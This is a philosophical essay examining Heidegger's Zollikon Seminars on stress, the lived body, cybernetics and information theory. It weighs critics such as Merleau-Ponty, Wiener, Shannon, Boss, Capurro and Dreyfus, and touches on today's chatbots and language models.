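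In March 1966, Heidegger applied the same approach to stress, which the group knew from a survey in a journal of psychosomatic medicine. He defines stress as a claim on someone, and thinks that people could not live without being claimed by something (p. 137). The German physician Herbert Plügge had observed that his own noisy children did not disturb him but the neighbour's did, though both might be equally loud on a sound meter. According to Heidegger, Plügge lets his own children be children, but not the neighbour's (pp. 142–143). Relief can also be a burden, as when a man retires and becomes depressed because nothing claims him any more. These examples show that the amount of stimulation is a poor measure of stress. Researchers can still study stress, however. The American psychologist Richard Lazarus argued in the same year that it depends on how a person appraises a situation, and psychologists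 have since studied appraisals with questionnaires.

### Merleau-Ponty and the organic body

The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty had already discussed many of these topics in *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945), including phantom limbs, one hand touching the other, and seeing anger in a gesture instead of inferring it. Heidegger does not mention him in the sessions on the body. He told the doctors that the French find it very hard to see the problem because they have only the word *corps*, for a physical thing (p. 89), and that French psychologists misinterpret everything as an expression of something interior (p. 91). Neither remark is fair to Merleau-Ponty, who wrote at length about the *corps propre*, one's own body, and had rejected that view of gestures twenty years earlier.

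Boss, whom the translators quote in a note on page 157, asserted without argument that Merleau-Ponty and Sartre got only halfway because they could not escape Descartes. Ciocan provides material for a better defence of Heidegger. He shows that Husserl was using the example of the touching hands by 1907, so Merleau-Ponty was not the first to use it either, and that Heidegger already spoke of bodying forth in his lectures on Nietzsche, which began in 1936. Heidegger's own contribution is to treat the *Leib* as a way of being instead of a special kind of thing. Ciocan also defends him against Sartre's complaint that *Being and Time* has only a few lines on the body. He takes the omission as a humble admission of difficulty, and in 1972 Heidegger did tell Boss that he had been unable to say more at the time (p. 231).

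Merleau-Ponty also had a detailed clinical case, which Heidegger lacked. Schneider, a German soldier with a brain injury from the First World War, could bring his hand to his nose if a mosquito stung him there, but with his eyes shut he could not point to his nose when a doctor asked him to. Heidegger's main example of how the *Leib* differs from the *Körper* is pointing, an ability Schneider lost through an injury to his *Körper*.

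*What is Phenomenological Bioethics?* (Coyne, 2023) criticises the philosopher Fredrik Svenaeus, who bases a medical ethics largely on Heidegger while also drawing on biology and medical research. Coyne argues that these sources do not fit together, because Heidegger allows only a coincidental connection between the *Leib* (the lived body) and the *Körper* (the physical body). His main evidence is Heidegger's 1972 remark that we have eyes because we are beings who can see, rather than seeing because we have eyes (p. 232). If so, it is hard to see what a doctor could learn about a patient's world by examining her eyes.

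"Coincidental" is too strong. Heidegger had accepted physiology as a necessary condition of our relationships, and he says that everything down to the last muscle fibre and hormone molecule belongs to human existence (p. 232). The remark about eyes also makes more sense alongside the session of July 1964, where he distinguished causes from grounds of being. Every colour, for example, has its ground in extension, although extension does not produce colour (p. 23). In that sense the ability to see is the ground of having eyes, because nothing would count as an eye unless it belonged to a creature that could see. The remark comes from a conversation that Boss wrote down, so it is limited evidence of what Heidegger thought in any case.

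Even so, Coyne is right that something is missing. A surgeon who removes a cataract changes what a patient can be involved with, and Heidegger never explains how a change in the *Körper* does this. He argues that chemistry cannot be the ground of human relationships, because there would then have to be "farewell molecules" (p. 155). But a mechanism can do something without having a separate part for it, as a clock can strike noon without having a part that corresponds to noon.

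Ciocan also finds a gap in how Heidegger relates the body to the understanding of being. Heidegger says that bodying forth does not occur in this understanding (p. 197), but he also says that the limit of bodying forth is the horizon of being in which a person lives (p. 87). Ciocan suggests that this understanding shapes the body but not the reverse. This removes the contradiction, but it also places the highest human capacity beyond the body's influence, much as the philosophers Heidegger criticised had done.

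Coyne recommends turning to Max Scheler and Hans Jonas, who studied how the lived body is connected with the organism. A follower of Heidegger could do that and keep the distinction between *Leib* and *Körper*, but would have to give up Heidegger's claim that one can only describe the body and that any attempt to explain it is meaningless (p. 157).

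## The human being as an information system, and the use made of the critique

Heidegger's claim that the lived body can only be described put him at odds with cybernetics, whose founders wanted to explain people, animals and machines in the same terms. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener started the field in the 1940s, and by the 1960s writers on psychosomatic medicine were borrowing its vocabulary. In a letter of 3 May 1965, Heidegger told Boss that the group would have to discuss what cybernetics is and where its foundation lies (p. 271). He then postponed the full discussion (p. 92) and never returned to it at length, so his view must be reconstructed from short remarks he made over three years.

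The earliest relevant passage in the seminars is from 9 July 1964. A participant had mentioned that Freud pictured the mind as an apparatus. Heidegger replied, "The remarkable thing is that something comes out of it," though he doubted that it was anything significant (p. 20). He said that one can look at human beings in this way, but asked whether one should. He added that cybernetics was becoming the universal science and that consciousness already counted as "a disruptive factor" (p. 21).

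The first half of this remark is a fair description of what the founders wanted. *D'univocité en rétroaction* (Rappin, 2021) describes the conferences of 1946 to 1953, where Wiener and other mathematicians met neurologists, anthropologists and psychologists to work out concepts that all their disciplines could share. The second half is harder to assess, because Heidegger named nobody who thought this about consciousness. He probably meant the same thing as in a lecture he gave in Athens in April 1967. *A Heideggerian Critique of Cyberbeing* (Polt, 2015) reports that he called human behaviour a "disruptive factor" there because nobody could yet predict it. Engineers use "disturbance" in much the same way, for anything that affects a system from outside its control, such as a gust of wind. They don't mean that the wind is unimportant or unreal.

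### The gun that aims itself

At the end of the session of 14 May 1965, Heidegger set the doctors a riddle based on a definition of the human being by a Mr Zerbe, published in that year's volume of a journal of psychosomatic medicine (p. 91). Zerbe defined the human being as "the configuration of a mnemonic-information plan", which groups of signals must direct towards a receiving station. The definition is easy to laugh at, and Heidegger gave the group none of Zerbe's reasons for it. He traced the definition to Wiener's description of an anti-aircraft gun that follows a plane by itself.

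If a bomber flies at 150 metres per second and a shell takes ten seconds to reach it, the gun has to point 1.5 kilometres ahead of the plane. In Wiener's kind of gun, an instrument tracks the plane and a calculator uses its past course to estimate where it will be. A sensor compares the direction of that position with the direction of the barrel, and a motor turns the barrel to reduce the difference. The sensor and motor then repeat these steps. Wiener called this feedback. In a passage that Rappin quotes, he defined it as controlling a system by putting the results of its action back into it.

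The size of the corrections determines whether the barrel settles on its target. If the barrel is 8 degrees off a fixed target and the motor turns it back by *k* times the error, the remaining error is (1 − *k*) times the old one. With *k* = 0.5, the error shrinks from 8 degrees to 4, 2 and 1. With *k* = 2.5, the barrel overshoots by 12 degrees, then by 18 and 27, alternating sides each time. Wiener asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any patients overshoot like this when they reach for something. Rosenblueth knew of patients with an injured cerebellum whose hands shake when they try to pick up an object. This similarity is the best reason for a doctor to be interested in the gun, but Heidegger did not mention it.

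### Why language has to become measurable

Heidegger then quoted Wiener's definition of the human being, which in the English edition reads "Man [is] an information [device]" (p. 92). The translators supplied both bracketed words, and "device" makes Wiener sound cruder than he was. The phrase may well come from the chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) in which Wiener treats an organism as a message. He introduced that idea as a metaphor, not a definition, although he took it far enough to argue that one could in principle send a person by telegraph. Heidegger's other quotations are closer to Wiener's position, since Wiener did think that speech sets human beings apart and that science has no access to a soul. Rappin quotes a similar remark, in which Wiener dismisses words such as "life" and "soul" as useless for scientific thinking.

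Wiener describes the human being as a talking animal, which Heidegger thinks only seems to agree with the Greek definition of the human being as the living being that has language. For Heidegger, to say something is to let it be seen, as when you call something a glass and it shows itself as a glass (p. 90). He argues that Wiener cannot stop at this view of language, because a scientific explanation of human beings must also explain what distinguishes them, which for Wiener is language. Since science, on Heidegger's account, deals only with what it can measure, cybernetics has to represent language as measurable, whether or not it is (p. 92). Heidegger compares this with Hegglin's principle about tears and sadness, since in both cases the method has settled what a human being is.

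The premise about science is the weak one, since a linguist can explain, without measuring anything, how English speakers turn a statement into a question. But Heidegger was right about the theory that cybernetics relied on. In 1948 the American engineer Claude Shannon defined the information in a message of probability *p* as −log₂ *p* bits. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely, "yes" carries one bit, whether the question was about tea or marriage. Shannon said openly that meaning was irrelevant to the engineering problem, so leaving it out is an objection only to people who use his measure to say what talking is.

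Wiener tried to give meaning a place in information theory by suggesting that information is meaningful when it reaches a mechanism that acts on it. By that standard, the temperature is meaningful to a thermostat, but not in the way a proposal is meaningful to a person who accepts it. A functionalist would answer that the thermostat's role is too simple, and that a more complex role would be enough for meaning of that kind. This is the same dispute as the one about the machine that shuts the window.

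On 6 July 1967 Heidegger returned to the subject in a conversation that Boss wrote down. He said that people no longer understood language from talking with one another but from the way a computer "speaks" and "calculates" (p. 214). Rappin shows from another text that Heidegger had in mind the kind of language he thought a machine needs, made up of signs that each have exactly one meaning and that the machine can reduce to a series of yes-or-no decisions.

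Heidegger was right that a computer can only handle language as something calculable, but today's language models, the programs behind chatbots, show that the language need not be free of ambiguity first. They learn from ordinary writing, with all its ambiguities, and can treat "bank" differently in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about money. They do this by computing a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Training adjusts the program to raise the probability of the one that actually came. The error is Shannon's −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the program gave to that word or piece, so it is 3 bits if *p* is 1/8 and 1 bit if *p* is 1/2. Heidegger's main worry, however, was about people, and psychologists could find out whether those who talk to such programs every day come to think of their own talk as prediction.

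### One brain informing another

On 6 July 1965 Heidegger discussed the claim that brain research is the fundamental science of the human being. He argued that if this were true, the real relationship between people would be a correlation between brain processes, and brain research itself would be only one brain "informing" another. When a researcher on holiday admired the statue of a god in the Acropolis museum, his brain process would be meeting the product of another brain process. Heidegger said that a researcher who protests that he does not mean it like that on holiday prides himself on consistency but is using "double- or triple-entry bookkeeping" (p. 95).

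Heidegger's joking comparison with double-entry bookkeeping works against him. Accountants enter every transaction in two accounts because the two have to agree, and a researcher can likewise describe one event both as activity in the visual cortex and as admiring a statue. Even people who say "nothing more" can often defend themselves. When Francis Crick wrote in 1994 that our joys and sorrows are no more than the behaviour of a vast assembly of nerve cells, he was explaining what joy is and could still accept that people feel it. The charge of inconsistency applies only to someone who thinks the neural description makes the other false or unnecessary. Such a researcher would also struggle to explain why anyone should believe his results, because evidence and reasons belong to the description he has given up.

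Heidegger made a better argument, in his own words, in a letter of 15 August 1966. Boss had sent him an article on molecular biology by a scientist named Schwyzer, who described both chemical processes and linguistic communication as the processing of information. Heidegger observed that this both reduces saying something to a series of mechanisms that set one another off and elevates chemical processes to the rank of language (pp. 277–278). The two look alike only because Schwyzer disregarded what is specific to each.

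Hormones illustrate his point. An endocrinologist may say that insulin "tells" cells to take up sugar, and everyone understands her. But this differs from a doctor telling her patient to eat less sugar, because the patient can disagree or ask what the doctor meant, and a cell can't. Some mechanism might still explain the patient's ability to disagree, but calling both cases "information" doesn't explain it.

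### Is a partial model harmless?

Heidegger made the harshest of these remarks on 23 November 1965. He said that if scientific thinking determines the concept of the human being, and researchers study the human being according to the feedback model, "the destruction of the human being is complete" (p. 123). But a model can be useful even if nobody claims it is complete. Some people with diabetes now wear a sensor that measures their blood sugar every few minutes and a pump that adjusts their insulin accordingly. The engineers who designed this system treated the wearer as part of a feedback loop only for regulating blood sugar. This has not destroyed the wearers as human beings, and it lets them sleep through the night.

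Heidegger gave a possible answer in his conversation with Boss on 6 July 1967. Physicists need models, he said, because they can no longer picture what they study. One model of the atom lets them calculate where a particle is, and another how fast it is moving. But a conversation is not hidden from us in this way, because we take part in it, and so he held that the concept of a model is meaningful "only in physics" (pp. 213–214). Boss later called models "superfluous and senseless" for understanding human nature (quoted in the translators' note, p. 214). This goes too far. A woman who has had a stroke may know what she wants to say and be unable to find the word. Taking part in the conversation does not show her or her doctor what has gone wrong, but a model of how people retrieve words might.

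A more modest objection is that a feedback loop reduces the difference between an actual value and a target but does not explain why that target is the right one. The patient and her doctor choose the range for the insulin pump, and they may set it a little high because she is afraid of fainting at work. Wiener would point out that information about results can also change the general method and not just the next correction, which he called learning, as Rappin notes. But this higher level of feedback needs a standard of success too. A biologist could say that natural selection has supplied the standard, since animals whose blood sugar fell too low did not survive. This explains why sugar matters to a body, but not why this patient ignores her alarm during her daughter's wedding. Somebody could add the wedding to the model as another target, but only after understanding what it means to her,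 and the model cannot supply that understanding. Doctors can use a partial model safely as long as they remember this limit.

### Boss and Capurro on "information"

Boss was the first to apply these remarks, in his textbook *Existential Foundations of Medicine and Psychology*. In *Heidegger über Sprache und Information*, an article published before the seminars, Capurro quotes Boss's acknowledgement that the Zollikon discussions helped shape the book and that Heidegger repeatedly criticised every philosophical passage in it. The textbook is therefore the closest thing to an authorised application of the seminars.

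According to Capurro, Boss attacked the theory that the nervous system reflects incoming information in a mirror of subjectivity and interprets it there. Some scientists had spoken of a phantom of the real world inside the nervous system. Boss asked what the mind would have to be like to recognise what it saw in such a mirror. If you explain how someone sees a table by putting a picture of the table in his brain, you still have to explain how anything sees the picture. This is a sound objection to theories that rely on mirrors or phantoms, but it does not affect the claim that a pattern of neural activity guides the hand towards the table without anything looking at the pattern.

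Boss also complained, much as Heidegger had in the letter about Schwyzer, that biologists had taken "information", a word for telling somebody something, and applied it to arrangements of matter in the brain. Capurro corrects him by pointing out that the Latin *informatio* could mean giving form to a thing as well as instructing a person, so a geneticist who speaks of hereditary information is not misusing the word. The mistake is to define information mathematically and then still think of it as a message with a meaning, which the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called a "semantic trap". Capurro's version is better because scientists can keep using the word if they say which sense they intend. It also agrees with a passage he quotes from Heidegger's writings on language, where Heidegger grants that scientific research into language has its own justification and objects only when people treat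 its view of language as the whole truth.

Others have used the seminars for different purposes. Kevin Aho argued in 2005 that they are important to the dialogue between Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty about the body. A critic of computing can also reach similar conclusions without the seminars, as Polt does. He uses the word "cyberbeing" for both the interpretation of everything as information processing and daily life in a world that revolves around it. He draws his account of cybernetics from the Athens lecture, among other texts, and his account of life online from *Being and Time*. He thinks the technology tempts people to be shallow but doesn't make them so.

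### Dreyfus, and the machines that succeeded

The best-known Heideggerian critic of artificial intelligence, the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, fifteen years before the German edition of the seminars, so his argument could not rest on the published text. It draws on *Being and Time* and on Merleau-Ponty. Dreyfus argued that people handle familiar situations through know-how that programmers could not turn into facts and rules. Someone who walks into a kitchen to make coffee, for example, doesn't first go through everything in the room to decide what is relevant. In 1989 Dreyfus helped to organise a conference in Berkeley at which Boss gave the keynote.

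Dreyfus and Heidegger both deny that people are information systems, but Dreyfus also predicted that computers would fail at tasks that require common sense. Recent systems have largely proved him wrong, though they did so by learning from examples rather than by following the kind of rules he attacked, so he was more right about the method than about the outcome. Heidegger's critique does not depend on this prediction. He conceded in 1964 that the mechanistic view yields something, and cybernetics alarmed him because it might succeed.

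Suppose that a language model controls a humanoid robot in a simulated kitchen and completes its task in 61 of 100 attempts. This would count against the view that a system trained largely on text could never control a body. The 39 failures would not support Heidegger, since the next model might succeed in 90 attempts. But the score would measure only how often the robot completed the task. To find out more, the testers could move the furniture, change the purpose of the task halfway through, or examine what goes on inside the model. A functionalist would count good results in such tests as growing evidence of understanding. Heidegger would still ask whether anything matters to the robot, but he gave no test for that.

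Heidegger also couldn't simply see whether a machine understands, as he claimed to see that Dr. K. was thinking when Dr. K. passed his hand over his forehead. In 1966, while the seminars were still going on, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning the user's statements into questions. Some people confided in it, although it followed only simple rules. Current chatbots are far more convincing, so the impression of being understood is even weaker evidence that they understand.

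In July 1967 Boss told Heidegger about a colleague, Dr. M., who held that psychotherapy is possible only if the therapist first turns the patient into an object. Heidegger replied that such a therapy could at best produce "a more polished object" (p. 215). His reply is unfair to treatments that work. If a widow talks to a chatbot every evening for two months, and then sleeps again and goes back to her choir, she is better, and her doctor has a reason to recommend it to others. But her recovery does not show that the chatbot understood her loss, since a device such as an insulin pump can also help a patient without understanding her.
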